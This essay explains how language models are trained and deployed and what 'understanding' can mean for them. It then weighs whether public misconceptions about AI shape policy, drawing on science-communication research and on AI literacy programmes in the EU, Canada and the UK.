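# Public misconceptions about what language models understand, and their effect on AI policy

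## How language models work and what "understanding" can mean

Language models are the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lay people, legislators and researchers variously believe that these models look up answers in a store of documents, think much as people do, or are a larger version of phone autocomplete. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) calls such beliefs folk theories, informal explanations of how a technology works that guide how people act towards it. Lin adds that researchers also hold folk theories alongside their technical accounts.

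Governments are deciding who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, what developers must disclose and which uses to restrict. A false belief about what a model is could distort those decisions. But it could also have little effect if people judge AI on other grounds, or if experts disagree about which beliefs are false.

### Training by prediction

*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a model that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In the book's illustration, a trained model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15.

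Before training, those three words have no advantage over any others. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations governed by numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, so the first predictions spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words). *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token would start with a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. That figure assumes an even spread, which a measurement in *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) supports. A barely trained model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens still gave nearly the same probability to all of them.

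| Word after "So long and thanks for" | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.00002 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.00002 | 0.15 |

A small correction, repeated an enormous number of times, moves the numbers from the middle column to the right-hand one. Suppose the training text continues with "all". The training software takes the probability *p* that the network gave to "all" and computes a penalty, −log₂ *p*. A probability of 1 in 50,000 gives a penalty of about 15.6, and a probability of 0.44 gives about 1.2. An algorithm then works out how each weight contributed to the penalty and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the procedure as guessing, checking and updating. Nobody has to label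 the data, because the text contains the right answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and similar adjustable numbers, and its training text ran to more than 15 trillion tokens.

Chang and colleagues saved copies of their models during training. Given the prompt "This is", an untrained model produced a string that included "gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta". After 100 rounds of correction, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. By 10,000 rounds, a model could write that something was "a great way to make a difference in your life". These models were very small, and larger models improve well beyond this.

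A language model learns more than grammar from predicting text, because good predictions often depend on facts. A model that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" has learned some arithmetic and some literary history. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the same process can also give it the habit of continuing "The professor said that" with "he".

To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

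### Further training and fixed weights

A model trained only to predict text tends to continue a request instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further, first on many thousands of requests paired with good responses. Then a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same request, and developers adjust the weights to make that response more probable. For mathematics and other subjects where software can check the result, they also reward correct answers directly.

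All of this further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin stresses this because many people picture a model's polite behavior as a removable filter over a neutral core. Companies do add filters, but those are separate from the further training.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. A conversation does not alter them, although a company may keep the conversation and use it to train a later model. People disagree about what the weights contain. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the models keep no copies of their training text, only numbers adjusted to reflect its patterns. This is accurate as a description of the file format, but models can reproduce snippets of their training text, as Lin notes, especially boilerplate and famous passages. This is called memorisation, which means that the weights store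 training text in a form that can be output again nearly word for word. Most output is not memorised, and the amount that is must be measured case by case.

### From model to deployed system

The network's input, called its context, is the text it is given to process. This includes the user's question, the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that the user does not see. Information in the context can change the answer without changing the network's weights. After the conversation ends, that information is not available in later ones unless the product has saved it and inserts it again.

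The product people use is a deployed system, which combines a language model with instructions, search, tools, stored memory and filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. The model requests a search through the same token prediction that produces the rest of its output, by generating a line of text in an agreed format, such as the word "search" followed by a query. Ordinary software detects the line, runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. In one example in Jurafsky and Martin, a model needs to find out which device besides the Apple Remote can control a certain program. The first search gives the program's name, the second finds nothing under that name, and the third, with the query reworded,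 finds the answer.

The tools added to a language model can affect its performance as much as the model itself. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The common claim that a chatbot knows nothing after its training date can therefore be wrong when the chatbot has tools to look up newer information, even though the model's weights don't contain that information.

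### Four questions in one word

Jurafsky and Martin advise caution with the word "understanding", since it can imply a kind of agency that a language model lacks, and they treat milder terms such as "learn" as convenient shorthand. Philosophers have not agreed on what understanding means either. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three varieties: having a concept, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping a principle that connects those facts. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) decline to define the term because they think a definition would give only false precision. Public debate adds to the confusion by treating four questions as one, although they require different evidence.

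One question is whether a model performs a task reliably. This concerns behaviour, so tests can answer it, within limits. Test questions may have leaked into the training text, which inflates the score. Results also carry over poorly from one task to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current abilities "jagged" because systems that excel on difficult tests still fail at some basic tasks.

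Another is whether the model has a world model, an internal representation that tracks the state of what the text is about and that the model uses to produce its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this a precise form. Take a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, *w*, is the living room; a camera turns it into an image, α(*w*); the first part of the network turns the image into internal activity, *f*₁(α(*w*)). Now let φ(*w*) be a simplified description of the room, say the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g* recovers that description from the internal activity:

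φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

The function *g* must be simple because a complicated enough decoder could work out the description itself, with no contribution from the network. Li and colleagues add that an equally simple function must not be able to read the description directly from the camera image, since the network would then have contributed nothing. To find out whether the network uses the representation, researchers alter it and check whether the output changes.

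Even a good world model may fall short of what people mean by understanding. Gupta and Pruthi borrow a thought experiment from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which a computer built of falling dominoes tests whether 641 is prime. A representation of every domino would predict every fall, but it would leave out the reason one particular domino never falls, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that one could count primality as part of the world model, but argue that such a broad concept would explain less and be harder to prove wrong.

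Whether a model is conscious, that is, whether it has experiences or feelings, is a separate question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats it separately from world models, and much of its discussion concerns functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. People who accept functionalism and people who reject it can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model is conscious. Lin holds that current systems are not conscious, but does not claim that the distinctions between model and system, or between competence and agency, prove this. Psychologists call it mental-state attribution when a user judges that a chatbot thinks, intends or feels, whether or not the judgment is correct.

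A language model's developers wrote its training procedure and can inspect every weight, but they mostly cannot explain why those billions of numbers lead to a given answer. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and has had partial successes, such as finding components that link a verb to its object. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings as poorly understood. It also reports that companies disclose little about how they build and test their most advanced models. A law can compel companies to disclose this information, but not to provide a scientific explanation that nobody has.

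Li and colleagues offer a case that separates three questions about a program: how well it performs, how it works, and whether people can understand its workings. In this case, a program announces the position on a tic-tac-toe board after each move by looking up the sequence of moves in a finished table. It never makes a mistake, so a player who relies on its announcements is right about its performance. If she concludes that the program must be keeping track of the board, she is wrong, because it contains only the table. She would also be wrong to think its workings mysterious, since anyone can read the table. Her friend, who knows about the table and therefore expects the program to make mistakes, is wrong about its performance. Someone who reasons that a language model "only predicts the next word" and so could never pass a law exam makes the same error as the friend. The premise describes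 the training correctly, but leading systems do pass such exams.

Which sense of "understanding" matters depends on the policy question. A hospital deciding whether to use a system for a routine task needs evidence that it performs that task well. If the patients will differ from those in the tests, the hospital also needs to know how the system gets its results, because a system that only looked up stored cases would have no answer for a new one. Rules on the welfare of AI systems would depend on whether those systems have experiences. A duty to give reasons for an automated decision would depend on whether anyone can find the reasons.

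### How a belief could reach policy

The belief that a language model contains copies of everything in its training text could affect policy through voters' demands. People who hold it may want companies to delete their writing from a model as one deletes a file, and legislators may respond. But these voters may care more about jobs, or legislators may not act on their demands.

Legislators' own beliefs affect policy more directly than voters' beliefs do. A legislator who thinks of a language model as a database may draft a definition that treats it as one, even if no voter has raised the issue.

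A legislator with no opinion about model weights may also adopt one from a civil servant, a company or a panel of scientists. More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to inform policymakers. OpenAI, whose explainer denies that its models retain copies, has a legal interest in whether they do. An adviser's error can enter a law even where the public is well informed, and educating the public would not correct it.

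Views differ on how much correcting such beliefs would help. Some think it would help a great deal, because ignorance of AI leads to bad policy and knowledge would fix this. Their view applies to AI what scholars of public attitudes to science call the deficit model, which attributes public doubt or error to a lack of knowledge. Under the rival contextual model, people judge science more by their own experience, values and trust in institutions than by facts. Others question whether the public can be taught the right answer, because experts have not agreed on one.

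## The case that ignorance of AI leads to bad policy

The deficit model is decades older than language models. In Britain it is usually traced to *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report from the Royal Society, the national academy of science. The report is better known as the Bodmer report, after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. It argued that better public understanding of science would make the country more prosperous, improve public and private decisions, and enrich people's lives.

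The group argued that almost every public issue has a scientific side, so citizens who hear rival interest groups argue about nuclear power or acid rain need some of the facts and some ability to judge the evidence. It wrote that Members of Parliament needed a much better understanding than they had. It took understanding to include the methods and limits of science as well as its findings, and a grasp of risk and uncertainty. A 1 in 100,000 chance of harm from a whooping-cough vaccine caused considerable concern, while parents with a known genetic risk would often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having a child with an abnormality.

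Bodmer's group expected informed people to tend to make better decisions, but did not promise that they would agree or reach the "right" decision. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes the deficit model as a bolder claim that public resistance to technology comes from ignorance, superstition and fear, so people who understood the science would view it more favourably and agree more with experts. It is fairly easy to measure whether people who know more science also like it more, but much harder to measure whether they make better decisions, and survey researchers mostly studied approval.

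Their main instrument was a quiz. American surveys in the late 1970s had largely asked people to rate their own knowledge. In 1988 Jon Miller in the United States and John Durant and colleagues in Britain developed factual questions instead, many of them true-or-false statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made". Surveys in both countries found that the public knew little textbook science, and many scientists and officials thought this explained growing scepticism.

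Social scientists objected to the deficit model, citing cases such as the Cumbrian sheep farmers who came to distrust government scientists after the Chernobyl accident. "Deficit model" became something of an insult. Nerlich (2017) quotes a definition that calls the model's view of communication "paternalistic". In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised the model for treating the public as a passive recipient of expert knowledge and called for dialogue, as the Royal Society recounts in its 2026 successor to the Bodmer report.

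### What the surveys found

Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004. For each survey they estimated how well knowledge predicted attitudes once they had allowed for sex, age and education:

attitude = *b*₀ + *b*₁(knowledge) + *b*₂(sex) + *b*₃(age) + *b*₄(education) + error

They put the *b*₁ values on a common scale and averaged them, which gave 0.08. Someone who knows more science than about 84% of the population is one standard deviation above average in knowledge. The model predicts that this person's attitude will be 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than that of a similar person with average knowledge. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 53rd.

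The link is small but consistent. Allum and colleagues added 200 hypothetical results of zero to allow for surveys they might have missed, and the average correlation fell only to 0.05. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

The average also hides large differences between topics. Adding up the coefficients in Allum and colleagues' model gives these estimates:

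| Knowledge tested | Attitude towards | Estimated link |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |
| Biology and genetics | Environmental science | 0.12 |

People's views of genetically modified food are almost unrelated to whether they know that lasers do not focus sound waves, and slightly more related to whether they know that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Allum and colleagues conclude that knowledge matters most when it concerns the technology in question, although they acknowledge that the last row fits this conclusion poorly.

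Given these figures, lessons in basic science are unlikely to win the public over. Even if knowledge explained the entire link, a very large rise in knowledge would shift attitudes only slightly. Allum and colleagues make no causal claim, and people who already like science may learn more about it.

Knowledge could still matter despite these figures. If it makes some people more favourable and others more hostile, the two effects can cancel out in an average. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study that linked high knowledge to both very positive and very negative views of agricultural biotechnology. The surveys also do not test the Bodmer report's own claim, because they measure whether people approve of a technology rather than how well they judge it, and a well-informed voter may have good reason to oppose one.

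*The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, a commentary by Besley and Yeo published in *Science Communication* in July 2026, argues that blanket warnings against the deficit model get in the way of a useful discussion about which information has which effect. Besley and Yeo accept that the link between knowledge and attitudes is weak, but point out that this finding concerns only textbook science knowledge and favourable attitudes. They see substantial evidence that other kinds of information can change beliefs and feelings, changes that often go with changes in behaviour. Such information covers risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, a person's own ability to act, and whether a source deserves trust. They add that even one-way communication can work if it is well designed.

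This supports providing information, but it supports only part of the deficit model. Facts about risks fit that model well. Information about what one's neighbours approve of, or about a scientist's honesty, works through trust and social ties, which the contextual model emphasises. A message that changes beliefs may also make them less accurate, and a company can use the same techniques to sell an unreliable product.

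### From a false picture to a misdirected rule

If Besley and Yeo are right, AI education may be most useful when it focuses more on how AI fails than on how engineers build it. The argument that ignorance leads to bad AI policy also depends on beliefs about failure, because a false picture of the system leads people to expect the wrong kinds of errors. For example, a Searchlight Institute poll found that many Americans believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Someone who believes this would expect outdated or wrong entries, but not a made-up journal article. A language model can make one up because it produces a reference one token at a time, and a plausible author, title and year may not belong to any real article.

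Someone who thinks of a language model as a database will trust a reference that needs checking. When invented references become a scandal, they may demand the wrong remedy, such as a law requiring companies to verify every document in their training data. This would prevent some mistakes, but a model trained only on accurate documents could still invent references.

People can also trust a model too much because they picture it as a person. An employer can usually rely on a lawyer who has passed a difficult exam to do simpler legal work. Language models' abilities are much less even, so people who see one do well at a hard task may use it for others that it does badly. In *VET*, an analysis of how Americans talk about AI, Morris (2026) attributes much of this to hype, and adds that purely utopian predictions may keep the public from criticising AI and developing rules to limit its harms.

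People can also fear the wrong things, and self-driving cars are a partial example. Morris mentions them for a different reason, to warn that people may adopt AI more slowly than the hype suggests. Morris cites figures from the robotaxi company Waymo to argue that the cars have a better safety record than human drivers, and writes that misunderstandings about that record are among the things that have slowed their introduction. A city that banned the cars to prevent accidents could end up with more accidents. But Morris also attributes public resistance to concern for drivers' jobs and to the view that machines should meet a higher standard than people. Neither is a factual mistake, and better statistics would not remove either one or the regulatory and infrastructure problems that Morris also mentions.

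People may also be unclear about what they are afraid of. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe protests whose posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Laws are similarly unclear, since some regulate "AI systems", others "AI-based systems" and others "AI technologies". Luccioni and LaCroix argue that if the term covers no single class of technology, any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail. That is too strong, because a law can regulate particular uses without settling what AI is. The EU's AI Act has a broad scope, but it places special duties on particular high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness.

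Luccioni and LaCroix blame the confusion on the heads of AI companies as well as on public ignorance. They say these executives encourage talk of catastrophe because a product that could destroy civilisation sounds powerful and valuable. If the two are right, some false beliefs come from people who know the technology very well, and teaching the public would not remove that source. It is also hard to say which fears are misdirected. Morris treats predictions of human extinction as exaggerated, but reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, has put the risk at 10%, 20% or even 50%.

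Misconceptions about language models don't always lead to misplaced trust, and misplaced trust doesn't always lead to bad policy. For example, a person who thinks of a chatbot as a database may still check its references after seeing a colleague embarrassed by a false one. Experiments can test whether explaining models to people changes their trust, but it is harder to test whether that change then alters the rules they ask for.

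### AI literacy as public policy

Governments have begun to treat ignorance of AI as a problem they should solve. Article 4 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act's preamble links AI literacy to safety, fundamental rights and democratic control. The duty began to apply in February 2025. No other jurisdiction has a binding, economy-wide duty of this kind, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface.

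The duty is now weaker. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced it with mere encouragement, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported. Under the compromise that took effect on 27 July 2026, organisations must "support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says the law requires no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. The regulator still advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

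Article 4 covers people who operate or use AI systems on an organisation's behalf. It may therefore reduce over-trust in an office or a hospital, but it does little to inform the voters and legislators who decide the rules.

Canada's main concern is that too few people and businesses use AI. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" and sets a target of raising business adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034. It cites an international study that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI systems. These two low rankings do not show that training would produce trust, and the surveys of science knowledge suggest that any such effect could be small. Besides training, the strategy promises privacy and online safety laws to give people better grounds for trust.

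Canada's federal government is spending $13 million on free AI courses for up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians*. The courses began in September 2026 and are also open to the general public. Counting only the students and teachers, the spending comes to about $12 per person.

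Britain has a larger target, which the government raised in January 2026 from 7.5 million to 10 million workers trained by 2030, Interface reports. Its partners include Google, Microsoft and IBM. Companies develop the short courses on the programme's website, and a public benchmark sets out what the courses should teach. The benchmark matters because corporate training, Interface says, often favours productivity over the tools' limits and failures. China has gone further in schools, where AI lessons are now part of primary and secondary education.

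The Canadian and British programmes follow the Bodmer report's argument about prosperity more than its argument about public decisions. Little is known about how well such training works even for its stated purpose. Interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. Measurement is part of the difficulty, since researchers designed the existing tests of AI literacy for students and the general population and had checked few of them beyond basic validity, according to a 2024 review cited by Interface. Interface recommends developing a sound workplace test before governments introduce any certificate, because a certificate without one could reduce training to box-ticking.

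## The case that trust and experience matter more than facts

Even a sound test of AI literacy would measure only what people know about AI, while the contextual model gives more weight to their experience and trust. The best-known case study for this view is Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which drew on long interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, about the advice government scientists gave them after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

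### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto the British uplands. Scientists and political leaders said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, and scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. Hill farmers could manage a ban that short, because they had few lambs ready to sell before late August. But after three weeks the government extended it indefinitely. In Cumbria the ban covered about 500 farms at first and 150 three months later, and those 150 were still restricted when Wynne's paper appeared. On some farms the restrictions lasted more than two decades, according to *Slow AI* (2026), an essay by Sam Illingworth, a professor of critical AI literacy at Edinburgh Napier University.

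The forecast relied on studies of alkaline clay, but the Cumbrian fells are acid peat. Alkaline clay binds caesium chemically, so plants cannot take it up. Lambs there would eat contaminated grass once and the danger would pass. In acid peat, caesium stays mobile, so roots drew it back into the grass and the lambs went on eating it. Scientists had studied upland peat before, but only for physical properties such as erosion. They worked out their mistake over the next two years, while contamination stayed high.

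The mistake cost farmers money. They could sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the price of marked lambs collapsed. Scientists advised them to wait, saying caesium levels would soon fall. Farmers who waited disrupted their yearly cycle and then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. Many lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply and sold them at a profit once the caesium had left the animals' bodies.

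Some of the advice also showed little knowledge of hill farming. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but hill farms have so little of it that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also ran an experiment in which they spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots and tested the sheep that grazed there. Farmers warned that sheep used to open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

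The farmers also had an older grievance. They lived near Sellafield, a nuclear site formerly called Windscale, where a reactor caught fire in 1957 and the authorities kept much of what happened secret. Many farmers believed that the caesium on their land came from Sellafield. When the interviewers asked why they rejected the scientists' denials, many talked about the fire. The interviewers at first thought this did not answer the question, but then realised that the farmers were explaining why they did not believe the people making the denials.

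Wynne drew up seven questions by which lay people judge expert advice:

| Question | What farmers saw in Cumbria |
|---|---|
| Does the knowledge work? | The three-week forecast failed |
| Do the experts' claims take account of what others know? | Scientists monitored sheep without considering where they grazed |
| Do their methods take account of it? | Scientists fenced in the sheep for the bentonite experiment |
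| Is the form of the knowledge familiar? | Scientists made confident, uniform statements to people used to uncertainty and to differences between farms |
| Are the experts open to criticism? | They did not admit their mistakes |
| Whom do they work for, and what is its record? | The authorities had been secretive about the 1957 fire |
| What related experience do people bring? | Farmers connected Chernobyl with Sellafield |

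None of these questions requires knowledge of radiation, and Wynne considers it rational to ask them. The farmers' answers were not always consistent. They accused scientists of having known all along that the contamination would last, and also of being too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. Many farmers had relatives or neighbours working at Sellafield and did not voice their suspicions in media interviews. Wynne thinks an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows". Wynne argues that trust depends on such relationships and on people's sense of who they are, so it is not a fixed quantity that a survey can measure or a publicity campaign can raise.

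The study shows how distrust can develop for good reasons, but interviews in one district cannot show how often it does. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* observes that researchers came to favour cases in which local people knew better than experts. Anyone who reads only these cases will therefore underestimate experts.

### Testing both models together

For years, researchers who favoured the deficit model mostly ran surveys and those who favoured the contextual model mostly did interviews, so their results were hard to compare. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested both models on the same data, the 1996 British Social Attitudes Survey. The survey could not measure a respondent's history with a ministry, so they used political knowledge as a substitute, reasoning that people who know more about politics are better placed to see how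 governments and companies shape science.

They then asked whether political knowledge changes the effect of scientific knowledge. In simplified form, with *S* for scientific and *P* for political knowledge, such a test looks like this:

attitude = *b*₀ + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃(*S* × *P*) + other factors

One extra point of scientific knowledge changes the predicted attitude by *b*₁ + *b*₃*P*. This effect is the same for everyone if *b*₃ is zero, as a simple deficit model implies. Otherwise, it depends on what else a person knows.

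Sturgis and Allum found that scientific knowledge clearly mattered, but that its effect depended on political knowledge. This counts against both the simple deficit model and dismissing scientific knowledge altogether. However, political knowledge is a poor substitute for what the farmers knew, since someone can know every party's policies and nothing about the 1957 fire.

*Attitudes to biotechnology* reached a similar result by another method, estimating what public opinion would be if everyone knew as much as the best-informed members of the public. Knowledge played an important part, but its effect varied with what the biotechnology was used for and with the person's social position.

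### When knowledge divides people

If ignorance causes disputes about risk, the people who know most should disagree least. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, tested this on 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, answered a science quiz and solved word problems. One problem says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and asks for the price of the ball. (It is five cents.)

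Respondents also answered questions about their values. Those whom Kahan and colleagues call hierarchical individualists, who accept clear social ranks and dislike collective interference in individual decisions, gave climate change an average risk rating of 3.15. Egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and more collective provision, gave it 7.4.

This gap was wider among people who scored higher on the quiz and the word problems. Higher scorers were slightly more concerned in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less concerned in the hierarchical group (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power was also wider among higher scorers.

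Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable behaviour for each individual. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can greatly affect their friendships. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about global warming may lose the goodwill of colleagues. People who reason well are also better at finding evidence for their own group's view and explaining away the rest. Kahan and colleagues offer this explanation provisionally and say that experiments are needed to confirm it.

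The effects are also small. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in concern within the hierarchical group, and a single survey cannot show that learning science changed anyone's mind. The quiz asked about topics such as electrons and antibiotics, not the climate. An Australian study that did test climate knowledge found that it could help, and warned against concluding that ideology "trumps" scientific literacy. *Key Insight*, a reply from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, agreed that information can make a difference, but only once a person's position on the issue no longer signals which side they are on.

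Most topics may not divide people in this way. Sturgis and colleagues found a positive link between knowledge and attitudes in almost every country. They report that earlier studies found negative links mainly in particular groups and on politically or ethically disputed subjects. The Cultural Cognition Project likewise says that many risks cause no cultural division. AI education would therefore likely widen disagreement only if opinions about AI became a sign of group loyalty.

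Both Wynne and Kahan and colleagues support the contextual model, but they describe different kinds of context. Wynne's farmers distrusted officials whose forecasts had failed, and better forecasts and an honest admission might have won some of them back. Kahan and colleagues describe loyalty to a group, which isn't based on an institution's record, so a better record may do little to change it.

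### From sheep farming to AI literacy

Illingworth argues that AI literacy programmes are repeating the Cumbrian mistake by treating a question about trust as a shortage of information. When people distrust AI, institutions tend to announce a gap in AI literacy and fill it with explainers and prompt-writing guides. Illingworth wants science communicators to help people decide when a tool deserves their trust, and to be honest about who built it, who profits from it and who bears the consequences when it is wrong.

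This criticism partly applies to Canada's AI strategy. A course on writing prompts would not help an employee who fears that managers will use a chatbot to cut jobs. But the strategy also promises privacy and online safety laws, which address some reasons for distrust.

Some of Illingworth's own evidence shows that people do lack useful information. In Dead Reference, a game Illingworth built, players try to tell real academic citations from ones that AI invented, and most do about as well as chance. At NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, expert reviewers missed more than 100 invented citations in 51 papers. A literacy course can teach people that a convincing reference may not exist, which gives them a reason to look it up. This would serve Illingworth's aim of protecting the steps at which people check.

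The comparison with Cumbria also depends on what the farmers knew. Illingworth credits them with detailed knowledge of their soils, but what they got right in Wynne's examples was about sheep, grazing and terrain. Wynne does not report that any farmer foresaw how caesium would behave in peat. Some ecologists told him that they had known the contamination would last and that the government had ignored their warnings, so on that point the officials needed to listen to other scientists.

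Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, object to calling people like these farmers "lay experts". They argue that the farmers were simply experts, whose knowledge came from experience and was not formally certified. Such expertise belongs to small specialist groups rather than the general population, so it is important to ask who has comparable knowledge of AI.

Some workers and patients can notice errors in a language model's output that its developers would miss. Suppose a hospital introduces a model that drafts notes of consultations. Nurses know which details the next shift needs and may notice that the drafts leave them out. Patients know what they told the doctor and can spot a symptom that the model made up. A developer who ignored them would repeat the mistake of the scientists who fenced in the sheep.

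But the nurse cannot tell from one ward how often the model fails in other hospitals, and the patient cannot tell from one note what the model's weights contain. Their experience may also go out of date when the company replaces the model, whereas hill farmers pass on a craft over generations. A chatbot's mistakes can also be harder to see. A farmer can see that a sheep is losing weight, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness may never find out that the answer was wrong. Most casual users can judge whether an answer is clear or convenient, but often not whether it is true.

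People do not always claim to know better than experts. In *Use of the deficit model in a shared culture of argumentation*, Wright and Nerlich studied a discussion among six people in Cornwall during Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among livestock. Several blamed rumours on the public's ignorance of science, much as the deficit model does. One man compared scientists to paramedics, whose work he would not try to do. Six people cannot represent the public, but some AI users may likewise want clear information from someone competent and have no local knowledge to offer in return.

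Wynne (2008) replied that critics such as Collins and Evans share a misconception, and asked whether these disputes are about expertise at all, or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. A patient may object to a machine taking notes during a private conversation, and a nurse may ask who gets the blame for a bad note. Neither needs technical knowledge to raise these points, and explaining accurately how language models work would not address them.

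### What distrust of a company can show

A person can have good reason to distrust an AI company and still be wrong about its model, as the dispute over Sellafield illustrates. Scientists denied that the caesium on the fells came from Sellafield, and they had physical evidence in the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio rises with age. It was about 2 to 1 in the fresh material from Chernobyl and about 10 to 1 in typical material from Sellafield. The scientists said the deposits clearly matched Chernobyl.

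The official account later changed. Only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been right to doubt the scientists' certainty, but those who thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong. Their distrust gave them a reason to ask for better measurements, but no way to find out where the caesium came from.

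Probability theory gives the general rule. When a company makes a claim, a listener should update the odds that it is true as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have memorised a certain book or not, and the company behind the model denies that it has. If the company would always deny it when the model had not memorised the book, but only one time in ten when it had, the denial raises the probability that the model has not memorised the book from 50% to about 91%. If the company would deny it either way, the probability stays at 50%. Complete distrust of the company is therefore a reason to disregard the denial, but not evidence that the model has memorised the book. To find out, someone has to test whether the model can reproduce the text.

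A voter who distrusts AI companies can have good reason to demand independent tests, access for outside researchers or liability for harm, without knowing what a model weight is. But a legislator who wants to write a technical claim about language models into law needs evidence about the models themselves.

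## The case that experts have no agreed answer to teach

Calling a belief about language models a misconception assumes that someone knows the truth. AI researchers, the obvious people to ask, were arguing about some of the central questions before ChatGPT existed. If researchers have no agreed answer, an AI literacy course may teach one side of an open dispute, and legislators who consult different experts may write different laws.

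*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that researchers used to agree that AI systems do not understand their data as people do, but that the fluency of language models changed some minds. One side now argues that these models truly understand language, citing their scores on tests of reading and reasoning. The other side replies that a model trained only on text has learned the form of language without its meaning. Such a model can use the word "tickle" correctly, but it has never felt a tickle because it has no body.

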